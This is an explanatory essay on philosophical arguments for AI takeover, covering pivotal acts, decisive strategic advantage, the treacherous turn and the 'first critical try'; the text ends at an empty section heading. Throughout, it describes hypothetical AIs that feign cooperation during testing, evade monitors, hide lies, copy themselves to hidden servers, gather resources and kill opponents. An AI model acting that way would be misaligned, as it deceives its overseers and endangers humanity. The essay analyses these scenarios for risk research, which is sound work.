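# The pivotal act and the decisive step in AI takeover arguments

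## How arguments for AI takeover are built

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world's future against humans' will, and humans cannot regain it. Philosophers and AI researchers have debated its likelihood for well over a decade. Much of the dispute concerns the decisive step, the moment when control passes to the AI for good. A related idea is the pivotal act, a protective action that would settle or greatly improve humanity's prospects. Both ideas rest on a longer argument about how an AI could get into a position to take over.

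### The basic terms

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize power, from two related scenarios. In one, a group of people uses AI to seize power over everyone else. In the other, AI spreads into so many parts of life that nobody can follow or steer events any longer. In a takeover, a company's AI might, for example, copy itself to servers that nobody can trace, gain control of factories and weapons, and from then on ignore every government. Bales distinguishes three ways people could be disempowered. They could fall under illegitimate control, lose the means to build a decent daily life, or lose all influence over where civilisation goes. Most writers on takeover have in mind the loss of influence, which does not require that anyone dies. Bales also points out that "AI gains great power" and "humans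 lose theirs" are separate claims, and that most of the discussion has focused on the first.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The standard book on the subject is *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who concedes in it that his definition is vague, as the sceptical Wilks (2019) notes. A system that outdid the best virologists, generals and fraudsters, each in their own field, would qualify, but a calculator or a chess program does not, because each outdoes people at only one kind of task.

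Not every takeover argument requires that much. Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy, requires only an AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. The AI must also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what it could do with power over people.

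Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its developers or humanity intend. A "goal" here is whatever outcome the system's planning selects for, and need not imply an inner life. Many failures have nothing to do with alignment. If an AI that trades shares loses money because it misjudged a price, it was pursuing the right goal badly. Carlsmith's example of misalignment is an AI that runs an electricity grid. Its designers intend it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its goals leads it to supply only one during certain storms, which it does competently.

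He then distinguishes a *fully* aligned system, which would not misbehave in this way on any physically possible input, from a *practically* aligned one, which does not misbehave in this way on the inputs it will actually receive. Practical alignment is enough to avoid disaster, but anyone who relies on it has to predict or control those inputs.

The grid AI does harm but poses no threat to humanity's future, because it doesn't try to get or keep power. It would be seeking power if it broke into outside computers to work out better ways of supplying its favoured town, or if it resisted the engineers who came to correct it. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or freedom from control because these help with almost any goal. The idea behind it, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI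 built to prove theorems and an AI built to sell shoes both do better with more money and more computers, and both fail if someone switches them off. Building on earlier work by Omohundro, Bostrom lists these intermediate goals as survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

Carlsmith treats an OpenAI experiment as a rudimentary case of an AI discovering that resources are useful. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves with blocks, and then to grab the ramps first and lock them away so that the seekers could not climb in. Carlsmith notes that nobody was trying to train this behavior away, so the result is little evidence of how hard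 that would be.

A common objection is that most humans plan well without seeking power. Carlsmith answers that whether people seek power depends on how much effort it takes. Few people will devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He takes another doubt more seriously, that training might teach an AI never to consider power-seeking plans in the first place, much as most people never consider murder. He replies tentatively that murder seldom serves anyone's ends, whereas power, by assumption, would serve the AI's, so the training would have to keep a capable planner from noticing something true and useful. He treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false, and lists it among the places where the whole argument is most likely to mislead.

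An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI drives extremely rapid growth in AI ability. For example, an AI finds a better way to train AIs, the successor trained that way finds several more, and each round goes faster than the last. Recursive self-improvement is the narrower case in which one system keeps improving itself. Carlsmith stresses that this kind of feedback can also fade, and he thinks takeover could be a serious risk without an intelligence explosion.

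### Seven links

Writers cut the argument into different numbers of pieces. In their survey Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AI systems might seek power, whether they might obtain it, and whether catastrophe could follow. The philosopher Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, uses four premises and Carlsmith six. Laid over one another, and with the later stages spelled out, these arguments give a chain of roughly seven links:

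1. People build a sufficiently capable AI.
2. Its goals conflict with theirs.
3. It chooses to act on those goals.
4. It goes unnoticed, or nobody manages to stop it.
5. It gains resources.
6. It takes the decisive step.
7. It keeps control without human help.

This sequence is a composite, and some takeover stories omit a step or combine two. The field has no agreed version. The Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute started a systematic review, *Solving the Right Problem*, because nobody had brought the existing accounts together.

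Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain why people would build and release an AI whose goals might conflict with ours. He imagines very clever chimpanzees who will design vaccines and win elections for people who set up the right incentives, but who would seize power for themselves if a good opportunity arose. During a pandemic, or when a rival nation was pulling ahead, somebody would use the chimpanzees. Anyone who refused would lose elections and markets to competitors who used them.

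The AI's choice to act receives less attention than it deserves, and in a later essay Carlsmith says that his earlier work left it too vague. An AI may have some reason to seek power but stronger reasons not to. He compares the AI to an employee who could hack her company's payment system for about $10 million, with even odds of getting away with it, and who would then have to live in hiding under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. An AI's decision depends on the same kinds of factors. Developers can try to change any of them, for instance by making the honest option more attractive or the dishonest one less likely to succeed.

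An AI attempting a takeover would have to overcome efforts to stop it. Governments, banks and AI companies all do some monitoring, and Carlsmith expects other AI systems to help them. He also expects humans to catch early, clumsy attempts at power-seeking, which should make everyone more careful. But correcting an AI may teach it the wrong lesson. If developers penalise it for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they cannot detect.

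A takeover is also limited by the resources the AI can get. It might steal or earn money, and rent computers or break into them, but a factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. Where machines still need human hands, the AI has to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten people to get their help. This dependence on people is also why keeping control should be a separate step at the end of the chain. An AI that got rid of its human opponents while power stations still needed human crews would soon lose its electricity.

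Critics complain that writers assert these stages more often than they trace them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds a notable lack of step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could become a catastrophic threat. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Detail tends to be missing about what happens after an AI tries to take over, as in Dung's argument. His premises cover why people could build a dangerous AI, why they would, why its goals would probably be wrong and why it would then try to disempower humanity. He covers everything after the attempt with one conditional, that an AI capable of disempowering humanity will do so if it tries. On a strong enough reading of "capable", this is close to true by definition, because the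 word already includes the ability to hide, gather resources, strike and hold on to power.

### Bostrom's scenario

The best-known story that covers all seven links of the chain is in chapter six of *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, summarises the story's four phases, which correspond to the links as follows.

| Phase | What happens | Links covered |
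|---|---|---|
| Pre-criticality | Researchers make a "seed AI" that becomes more and more helpful in improving itself | Building a capable AI (begun by people) |
| Recursive self-improvement | The seed AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement and sets off an intelligence explosion | Building a capable AI (finished by the AI) |
| Covert preparation | The AI forms a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if need be, escapes human control | Choosing to act; going unnoticed; gaining resources |
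| Overt implementation | The AI goes ahead in the open, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove opposition | The decisive step; keeping control |

The argument depends on the AI's goals conflicting with ours, but no phase of Bostrom's scenario explains why they do. The scenario assumes the conflict, and Bostrom discusses the relation between intelligence and motivation in the next chapter.

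Half of the phases go into making the AI very capable. Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI with all six already outclasses its opposition in most of what the remaining links require, which is why the last two phases can pass so quickly.

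Covert preparation depends on what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, he imagines years in which smarter driverless cars crash less and smarter military robots kill fewer bystanders, so people conclude that smarter means safer. Researchers then test a seed AI in a closed environment, find it cooperative, and let it out. But a weak AI with bad goals would also cooperate, because misbehaving would only get it corrected. The AI need not have plotted from the start. Suppose its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. For a long time the best way to do that is to give good answers and earn money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides this until nobody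 can stop it. In both versions, good behaviour in testing is weak evidence of good behaviour later, because AIs with good goals and AIs with bad ones would both pass.

### What follows from the shape of the argument

Since every link has to hold, the probability of the whole chain is a product:

P(chain) = P(link 1) × P(link 2, given link 1) × … × P(link 7, given links 1 to 6)

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its links, each taken given the ones before, so it cannot be higher than that of the least probable link. If the decisive step had a 1% chance even after everything else had gone the AI's way, the chain would have at most a 1% chance. A critic therefore only has to show that one link is weak, while a defender has to support all seven. Small doubts also compound. If each of the seven links has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before, the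 chance that all of them hold is about 48%.

Splitting an argument for AI takeover into stages and multiplying their probabilities can make takeover seem too unlikely, which favours the critics. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so an argument with more stages comes out less likely, whatever its merits. The *Threat Model Literature Review* suggests that Carlsmith's six premises may bias his estimate downwards for this reason. People also find it hard to imagine how differently they would see the later stages if the earlier ones had come true. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems, but adds that using fewer premises can hide how much an argument assumes. He restated his own case in three premises as a check, but doubted that it helped much. An estimate for a takeover that depends on secrecy also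 leaves out other routes, such as an AI gaining power openly by being useful.

The links also differ in who finds them hard. Building a very capable AI is hard for its makers, and the AI can't contribute until some version of it exists. A conflict of goals takes no effort from the AI, but the makers have to work hard to prevent it. Staying hidden and gathering resources can be hard for both sides, and how hard depends on how good the other side is. The decisive step, and keeping control afterwards, are mainly hard for the AI. So the link that takes the most work need not be the least probable. Building the AI may well take the most work of the seven, but large companies are spending fortunes on it, whereas in most of these stories only the AI is working towards the decisive step.

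The links are also not independent. In his later essay, Carlsmith observes that much of the classic literature assumes an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that it could take over if it tried. If an AI could win easily by many different routes, its choice to act needs little further explanation. It doesn't have to fear failure, it can pick a route that violates none of its scruples, and it needs only a slight preference for controlling the world over its best peaceful option. Without an easy win, the choice becomes a real gamble, which an AI with modest ambitions might well decline. Hiding and gathering resources also get easier as the AI's lead over everyone else grows. Estimates of the individual links differ widely, and much of the difference comes from disagreement over whether the most important link is building a sufficiently capable AI, after which the rest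 more or less follows, or something the AI would still have to accomplish once it existed.

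## What a pivotal act is, and how it differs from a decisive strategic advantage

A sufficiently capable AI might try to seize control of the world, or people might use it to make sure that no AI ever does. Writers have called both a "pivotal act", but the term now properly refers only to the second.

### Yudkowsky's definition

Yudkowsky wrote up the idea in 2015 for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that are now on the forum LessWrong. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, this means an action that changes the whole strategic situation, either by ensuring that humanity's future goes well or by drastically raising the chance that it does. The opposite is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference on the same timescale.

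Yudkowsky calls the definition of a pivotal act "guarded", meaning that people should take special care not to stretch it. He thinks people are tempted to stretch it when their project turns out to matter less than they had hoped and they keep arguing that it is relevant. Suppose a funder offers grants for preventing an AI catastrophe. An applicant would rather write a paper about robotic trucks and unemployment, because they know how to finish it. To justify the grant, the applicant argues that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race.

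Each step of that argument could be true, but by the same standard almost anything affects the far future a little. A term that covered the trucking paper would therefore not help people decide what to work on. Yudkowsky would prefer to calculate how much each project helps, but nobody has solid numbers, so he settles for a rough line between actions that transform the situation and actions that contribute to it.

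### How the meaning changed

Until November 2021, the Arbital page used "pivotal" for any event that settled whether humanity won or lost, or that drastically changed the chance of either. The word therefore covered disasters, and the page's first example was a misaligned AI taking over the universe. Later examples included hopeful events, such as making humans much more intelligent.

Another researcher complained that this made simple questions such as "What is the easiest pivotal act?" ambiguous. The answer depends on whether destroying the world counts, because that looks far easier than saving it. Most people in the field already used the phrase only for good acts. Yudkowsky had suggested "pivotal achievement" for those, but hardly anyone adopted it. With Yudkowsky's agreement, the researcher rewrote the page on 16 November 2021 so that "pivotal" referred only to good events.

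This history helps explain why some people still call an AI's seizure of power its pivotal act, which would have been correct under the old definition. The phrase also became popular only around 2020 and 2021, and many people seem to have picked it up from context without reading the page. In ordinary English, "pivotal" just means decisive, which a seizure of power is. It is clearer to call the AI's move the decisive step, because an AI taking control for itself can break almost anything it doesn't need, while a protective act has to leave people alive, safe and able to build a good future.

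Despite the narrower definition, some people apply the term to anything that delays dangerous AI by a few years. But a delay is pivotal only if somebody can use the extra time to achieve lasting safety. A six-year delay would be enough if a second plan were sure to succeed in that time. Without such a plan, the same danger arrives later. Destroying the world's advanced AI chips once would therefore not be pivotal, because people would make more.

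The word "act" misleads people too, because it suggests one sudden deed. Defenders of the term point out that any series of steps can be given one name. "Uploading a researcher", or copying a person's mind into a computer, would take an enormous number of steps over years. Whoever performs the act also doesn't have to rule the world. One defender imagines an article so clear and so widely read that nobody able to build a dangerous AI would do so by accident. If nobody wanted to build one on purpose either, publishing the article would be a pivotal act. People disagree about whether an international treaty could count.

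### Testing the definition

Yudkowsky uses examples to show which acts count as pivotal. The first is a dialogue in which Alice and Bob try to find a safe way to use an AI they do not trust. They keep finding ways the AI could escape or manipulate people, and keep adding restrictions. In the end they allow the AI only to produce formal proofs, in standard set theory, of theorems that people chose beforehand. A simple program checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable.

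Such an AI might well be safe, but nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would save the world. It could speed up mathematics, which is useful for alignment research, but its contribution would be small compared with all the other ways mathematics advances. Yudkowsky concludes that building it would not be a pivotal act, though he would change his mind if someone thought of an exceptionally clever use for it.

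He does not count an achievement as a pivotal act, however impressive it is, if it leaves the alignment problem unsolved. His examples are curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

Yudkowsky's next example does qualify as a pivotal act. Developers build an AI that can design advanced technology, but they restrict it from modelling human minds in any detail. They tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as few errors as possible. They then upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, so each researcher gets about 27 years of thinking in one day of outside time.

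The researchers still have to solve alignment, and they might fail. Yudkowsky counts the upload as pivotal anyway, because it gives them practically unlimited time to check their work instead of forcing them to rush. The AI is also indispensable, rather than one contributor among many, because without it there would be no uploaded researchers. An act can therefore be pivotal without guaranteeing success, if it improves the odds enough.

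The paperclip maximizer is a standard thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI improves itself and then turns everything it can ever reach into paperclips. Building it is an existential catastrophe because it settles the future for the worse. Building it would also have been called "pivotal" before the term's definition was revised in 2021.

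An event can kill many people without belonging to either category. In Yudkowsky's example, robotic cars in many cities malfunction at the same moment and deliberately run over pedestrians, but humanity recovers and its long-run future is much the same. That classification depends on a forecast of the aftermath. If the deaths led every major government to ban advanced AI permanently, the malfunction would have changed humanity's prospects a great deal. The deaths might instead persuade governments to rush to build their own AI, each believing it would be more careful than the others.

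He also compares AI development to dealing cards. Most cards are ordinary AI systems, such as chess programs and voice assistants. The aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for bad ones. Dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops it.

| Card | Yudkowsky's verdict |
|---|---|
| Raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% | Pivotal |
| Permanently prevents any ace from appearing | Hugely significant, but not necessarily good |
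| Raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% | Highly desirable, but not pivotal |
| Makes the dealing 1% slower or faster | Not significant |

The comparison is partly an answer to the claim that companies will build voice assistants rather than superintelligence because that is what customers want. In it, a voice assistant is an ordinary card, and dealing one leaves the aces in the deck.

The definition of a pivotal act gives no exact cut-off between one percentage point and eighty. Yudkowsky lists borderline cases, including a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies and a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120. But his potential pivotal acts include enhancement that makes the best minds significantly smarter than any unenhanced human, presumably because hard research depends more on the most able people than on the average person.

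He wants a strict definition mainly because it is useful in AI design. An AI that does one limited job might be much safer to build than one that can do anything, so he asks which limited job would make it worth building. Safety alone is easy to achieve. Google Maps is safe in this sense, and so is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but neither will protect anyone from a superintelligence. It is hard to find a job that is limited enough to be safe and still changes humanity's prospects.

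### Is it a useful concept?

Under the card comparison, none of forty projects would be pivotal if each raised the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, even though together they would raise it from 50% to 90%. Critics of the term think safety usually comes from many small contributions like these. One critic on LessWrong argues that "pivotal act" creates an artificial gap between a few heroic deeds and everything else, and encourages people to dream up heroic deeds.

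This critic calls the term a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. Reducing the risk from AI is complicated and ambiguous, while inventing a machine that stops all dangerous AI is a clear task but possibly an even harder one. The critic also challenges readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

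The critic uses a nuclear power plant to illustrate how safety works. Engineers make a plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that one failure does not lead to the next. Firefighters may occasionally save a plant by heroic effort, but most of its safety comes from these measures. The equivalent in AI would be many pressures towards good outcomes. For example, companies might find that better-aligned systems also make better products. The critic claims only that the world might turn away from disaster without anyone being able to identify when it did, not that this commercial pressure would be enough by itself.

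A defender of the term replies that AI may be an exception to the rule that single events rarely decide things. If AI would destroy the world by default, and no gradual process is on course to prevent it, then somebody has to do something drastic. On this view, it doesn't matter how rarely such acts succeeded in the past, because an act can be necessary even if it is unlikely to succeed. The defender also thinks that vague plans seem more hopeful than they should, because they hide difficulties that a specific plan makes visible.

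The reply assumes that AI is catastrophic by default and that gradual measures fall short. If so, past history is a poor guide, but the two sides disagree about whether gradual measures fall short. The critic accepts that it is worth asking where any plan ends and why the world would then be safe, though that question applies to a plan made of many small improvements as well as to one large act.

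### What a decisive strategic advantage is

A pivotal act is an action, whereas a decisive strategic advantage is a position. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, and asks separately whether the holder would use it. Grace (2014) sets out Bostrom's two questions in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to his fifth chapter. The first is whether a single AI project will gain such an advantage, and the second is whether it will then form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

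Readers of the guide argued about whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its industry, and would have survived the loss of a few cities. Nobody can be sure, because the United States never tried. An AI, or the people watching it, might be similarly unsure whether it has a decisive strategic advantage.

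Whether an AI has a decisive strategic advantage also depends on its opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner might have to be safe from every present and future attack. An AI that destroyed itself while wiping out humanity would not have had a decisive strategic advantage. For this reason Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, adds the term "major strategic advantage" for an ability to cause a global catastrophe, which he takes to mean at least ten million deaths.

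An actor much stronger than everyone else may still not get its way. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed against far weaker opponents. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where at most a few hundred people with stone-age tools have driven off every attempt at contact.

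He concedes that outsiders have little to gain from the island. His argument is also about whether a country could impose its values without doing morally unacceptable harm, and an AI that did not care about human lives would not have that constraint. Mateusz allows that an AI might be able to take over the world but not be able to give any one country reliable control of it.

He is writing about the rivalry between the United States and China, and much recent work also applies the term to countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the expectation that a leading country could turn its lead into a permanent global advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats gaining the advantage and using it as separate problems. It also warns that advanced AI will probably have its own goals. A government that thought it had gained a decisive strategic advantage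 might then find that its AI had gained one instead.

How likely anyone is to get so far ahead depends partly on how smoothly AI improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a very advanced AI might overwhelm rivals who had only today's systems, but not rivals one small step behind. If each improvement is small, no single step gives a decisive advantage over close competitors. A small lead could still grow if each AI found more efficient ways of training the next, unless those gains shrank with every round.

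In Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better technology still has to outpace the rest of the world. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to do so, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. Grace adds that even an AI worth more than all human labour might have no strategic advantage, because different owners would control different copies, which would not act together.

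Carlsmith therefore defines a *unilateral* decisive strategic advantage, which an AI has if it could take over by trying, even without the cooperation of any other AI. He counts copies and successors as one AI if they have a common origin and work towards the same outcome. A million copies of one model could have this advantage together, but AIs from two companies that happened to have similar goals would count as a group, and groups raise further problems.

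He thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from getting into this position by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. He also warns that there may be no exact moment when an AI gains the advantage. One AI might have a 5% chance of winning, its successor 30% and the one after that 90%.

| Term | Kind of thing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Ability | An AI could disable every army but has not tried to |
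| Decisive step | Act | The AI disables every army at once |
| AI takeover | Outcome | The AI runs the world and nobody can remove it |
| Pivotal act | Act | People use an AI to upload researchers, who get centuries to work on alignment |

An AI that could take over might not want to, so the ability does not guarantee the act. An AI could also take over without ever having had a secure advantage, if it gambled at poor odds and won. Sotala imagines two AIs that are both preparing to take over. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to strike early, even with a slim chance of success.

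### The first critical try

The phrase "first critical try" comes from Yudkowsky. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, he says he thinks people could align a powerful AI if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that the methods that work might turn out to be simple. He gives the example of neural networks, most of which for decades used a complicated function called a sigmoid that passes information poorly through many layers. Researchers later found that a much simpler function, which outputs the larger of its input and zero, works much better. Yudkowsky expects humanity to face its first dangerous AI while its alignment methods are still, like sigmoids, complicated and less effective.

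Carlsmith connects this idea to decisive strategic advantage. As long as no AI could succeed at a takeover, people are safe from one even if an AI wants it. The first critical try comes when an AI could succeed, because from then on safety depends on what the AI chooses. People may not realise when this happens.

He then shows that little follows from the phrase alone. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water could not learn from the mistake if the water were fatally poisoned, but nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. Every irreversible risk has a first try in this sense, including a small scientific experiment near a supervolcano. Showing that AI is different requires showing that failure is reasonably likely.

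A real chance of failure does not prove that success takes great skill. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 10% chance that the experiment will set off the volcano. Every way of doing the experiment might be safe without the scientist knowing it. Similarly, ordinary training might never produce an AI that pretends to be aligned to gain power later. Developers would then pass the first critical try without having solved that problem, although they would have taken a terrible risk.

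People also sometimes succeed on a first try, as they did with the moon landing. Carlsmith says they usually do this by practising in situations that are less dangerous but similar enough to learn from. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls the AI version of the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can safely test an AI only where bad behaviour would do limited harm, but they need its good behaviour to carry over to situations where bad behaviour would be catastrophic.

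People can have this kind of confidence in ordinary life. Carlsmith is quite sure that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. An AI is harder to judge because its work may be too complicated for people to tell whether it is behaving well, it may hide its motives, and developers have only a limited understanding of what goes on inside it. Safe tests also become fewer as AI gets more capable. For example, developers could not safely hold a long conversation with an AI that was good enough at manipulation.

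More critical tries will follow the first, because each more powerful AI brings new dangers. But Carlsmith thinks that succeeding on the first try would be real evidence that the developers' methods worked, and that the AI they had made safe could help with the next try.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the problem in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a gap between "Before" and "After". Adler explains in a review of the book that developers can test their ideas only before an AI is able to kill everyone, and the ideas have to work afterwards on the first attempt. The book's online material compares this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. Bob could first be the mock dictator of a town for a while, but the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an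 army.

In the comments on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a sceptical alignment researcher objects to this argument that there won't be a single day on which everything changes. Bob would start as an intern, become a manager, then run a real town and later a province. For disaster to come without warning, every version of Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher instead expects to see failures that grow in size along the way, so people would lose control only after missing many chances to prevent it.

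Yudkowsky's side replies that even with gradual progress, an AI that can take over differs from the ones before it, since a treacherous turn would come only once an AI could win. Developers may catch and correct many earlier failures, but they still can't test whether the corrections work on an AI that could take over. Another participant answers that a difference between two situations may not matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

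The sceptic gives good reasons to expect warnings. Even a defender of the Before/After argument concedes that an AI might gamble on poor odds because it expects more powerful AIs later. Warnings help, but they don't show that the repairs people make in response will still work once an AI is able to win. Yudkowsky and Soares establish that there is one situation nobody can safely test in advance, but they need further arguments to show that methods which worked until then would probably fail in that situation.

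### Three meanings of "the hardest part"

People who call the final step of a takeover, or of a rescue, "the hardest part" can mean quite different things. A review of the same book in Lawfare separates how hard alignment is from whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and treats what happens before the first superhuman AI as a further open question. The word "hardest" needs similar care. It can mean any of the following:

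- **Hardest for an AI to become capable of.** The step needs more intelligence or knowledge than anything before it.
- **Hardest to carry out in the physical world.** The AI knows what to do, but still needs materials, machines, time and perhaps human help, and others may resist.
- **Hardest for people to have done safely on their behalf.** An AI could do it, but people can't be confident that it will do what they meant and nothing worse.

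The example of the uploaded researchers shows that solving one of these difficulties can leave the others unsolved. An AI might need extraordinary ability to work out how to copy a human brain. Even with a design, somebody would still have to build the scanner and enough computers to run fifty minds at 10,000 times normal speed. The people in charge would also have to know that the copies were faithful and that the AI had not hidden something harmful in a machine they did not understand.

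Safe delegation matters a great deal for a pivotal act, because people want the AI to act for them. An AI taking power for itself doesn't have to satisfy anyone else, so the difficulty of the decisive step lies in ability and execution. The same AI may well be able to perform a pivotal act and take power. Arbital's term "advanced agent" covers any AI able to cause either an existential catastrophe or a pivotal act, and the researcher who revised the page expects both abilities to arrive together. On that view, developers could have an AI capable of a pivotal act well before they knew how to make it perform one.

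Yudkowsky's claim about the first critical try concerns whether people can safely delegate to an AI. He can consistently hold that controlling a superintelligence is extremely hard for people and that defeating people would be easy for a superintelligence. The objection that chip factories take a long time to build is about execution. It may be a good reason to doubt a fast takeover, but it does not make the AI any easier to trust.

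## The argument that capability is the crux of takeover

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to defeat humanity easily. If he is right, building a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals largely settles the outcome, and the later steps of a takeover matter little. Carlsmith has examined this argument premise by premise, and most of it depends on how easy a takeover would be.

### The strong thesis

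The strongest form of the claim is the second item in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. He says a mind with enough cognitive power and even a modest channel for influencing the world would not find it difficult to gain overwhelming capabilities and stop needing human infrastructure. The channel could be an internet connection, or perhaps just a person who reads what the AI writes. The AI would start without weapons, factories or money and get what it needed through the channel, for example by emailing instructions to laboratories that make molecules to order.

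Yudkowsky offers the laboratories as a lower bound on what such a mind could do, since something much better at planning than he is should find a route at least as good. He thinks other abilities would also be dangerous enough, such as breaking into the internet and building a smarter successor on hacked computers, or understanding people well enough to operate them like machinery. Showing that one route would fail therefore doesn't refute the thesis, although a critic can fairly ask for at least one route that survives close inspection.

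He uses "cognitive power" to mean the ability to work out what will get results. He avoids the word "intelligent" here because he thinks people hear it as a kind of status. They imagine a superintelligence as someone with an extra degree, and can't see why that would be dangerous.

The word "enough" could make the thesis true by definition, like "capable" in Dung's argument. The thesis is substantive only if companies could build a mind at that level, and if good thinking is the main thing a takeover requires, so that the AI could get materials, time and human help fairly easily once it knew what to do with them. The thesis also leaves open whether the AI would want to take over. Yudkowsky argues separately that it would.

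Yudkowsky and Soares combine the two claims in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die, because those methods would give the AI strange motivations that nobody chose and people would lose the conflict that followed. Defenders of this view often compare the conflict to a game of chess against a strong program. A beginner can't predict the program's moves but can safely predict who will win.

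The chess comparison explains how someone can be confident about the result while knowing little about how it will come about. But chess players start with equal pieces, and a grandmaster with only a king would lose to a beginner with a queen. An AI would start with far fewer resources than humanity, so the comparison works only if skill can make up for that.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI start-up Mechanize, complain that people worried about AI have no standard argument that a critic could answer. They think the book comes closest to one, but suggest that it lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect.

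### Carlsmith's reconstruction

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, tried to write out the argument he found in Bostrom's book and in much of Yudkowsky's work. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

1. People will build AIs that make and carry out plans, and that care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful.
2. Some of these AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success, by many different routes.
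3. Most of them would gain at least something from having taken over, compared with their best peaceful option.
4. Because of premise 2, such an AI can find a route that doesn't violate its inhibitions.
5. Because of premise 2, it doesn't have to worry about failing.
6. It will therefore choose to take over, if it is rational.

Premise 1 mostly describes what companies are trying to build. A customer who asks an AI to run a business or design an experiment wants it to plan, stick to its plan and get results. Carlsmith is less sure that these AIs will look far enough ahead. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take a month. In his 2025 restatement of the argument, he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that pursues anything over unlimited time. But an AI that helps a company grow over five years might look far enough ahead.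 Training could also produce a longer horizon by accident, for instance if an AI understood "harmlessness" as a duty to minimise harm in the distant future.

Premise 2 is close to Yudkowsky's thesis. It is a little stronger than the claim that an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, because it adds that the AI has many routes to choose from. Carlsmith calls this an extremely intense level of capability. He suspects that many people who dismiss AI takeover do so because they doubt that any AI will reach that level, and that they would be much more worried if they took the premise seriously.

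A high chance of success supports premise 5, and a wide choice of routes supports premise 4. Carlsmith expects the two to go together, since an AI that could win despite almost any obstacle probably has several ways of winning. But an AI could have a high chance of success with only one route. If it ran every power station on Earth, for example, it might be almost certain to succeed by cutting off electricity, and a firm inhibition against doing that would be enough to stop it.

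### Would the AI gain anything?

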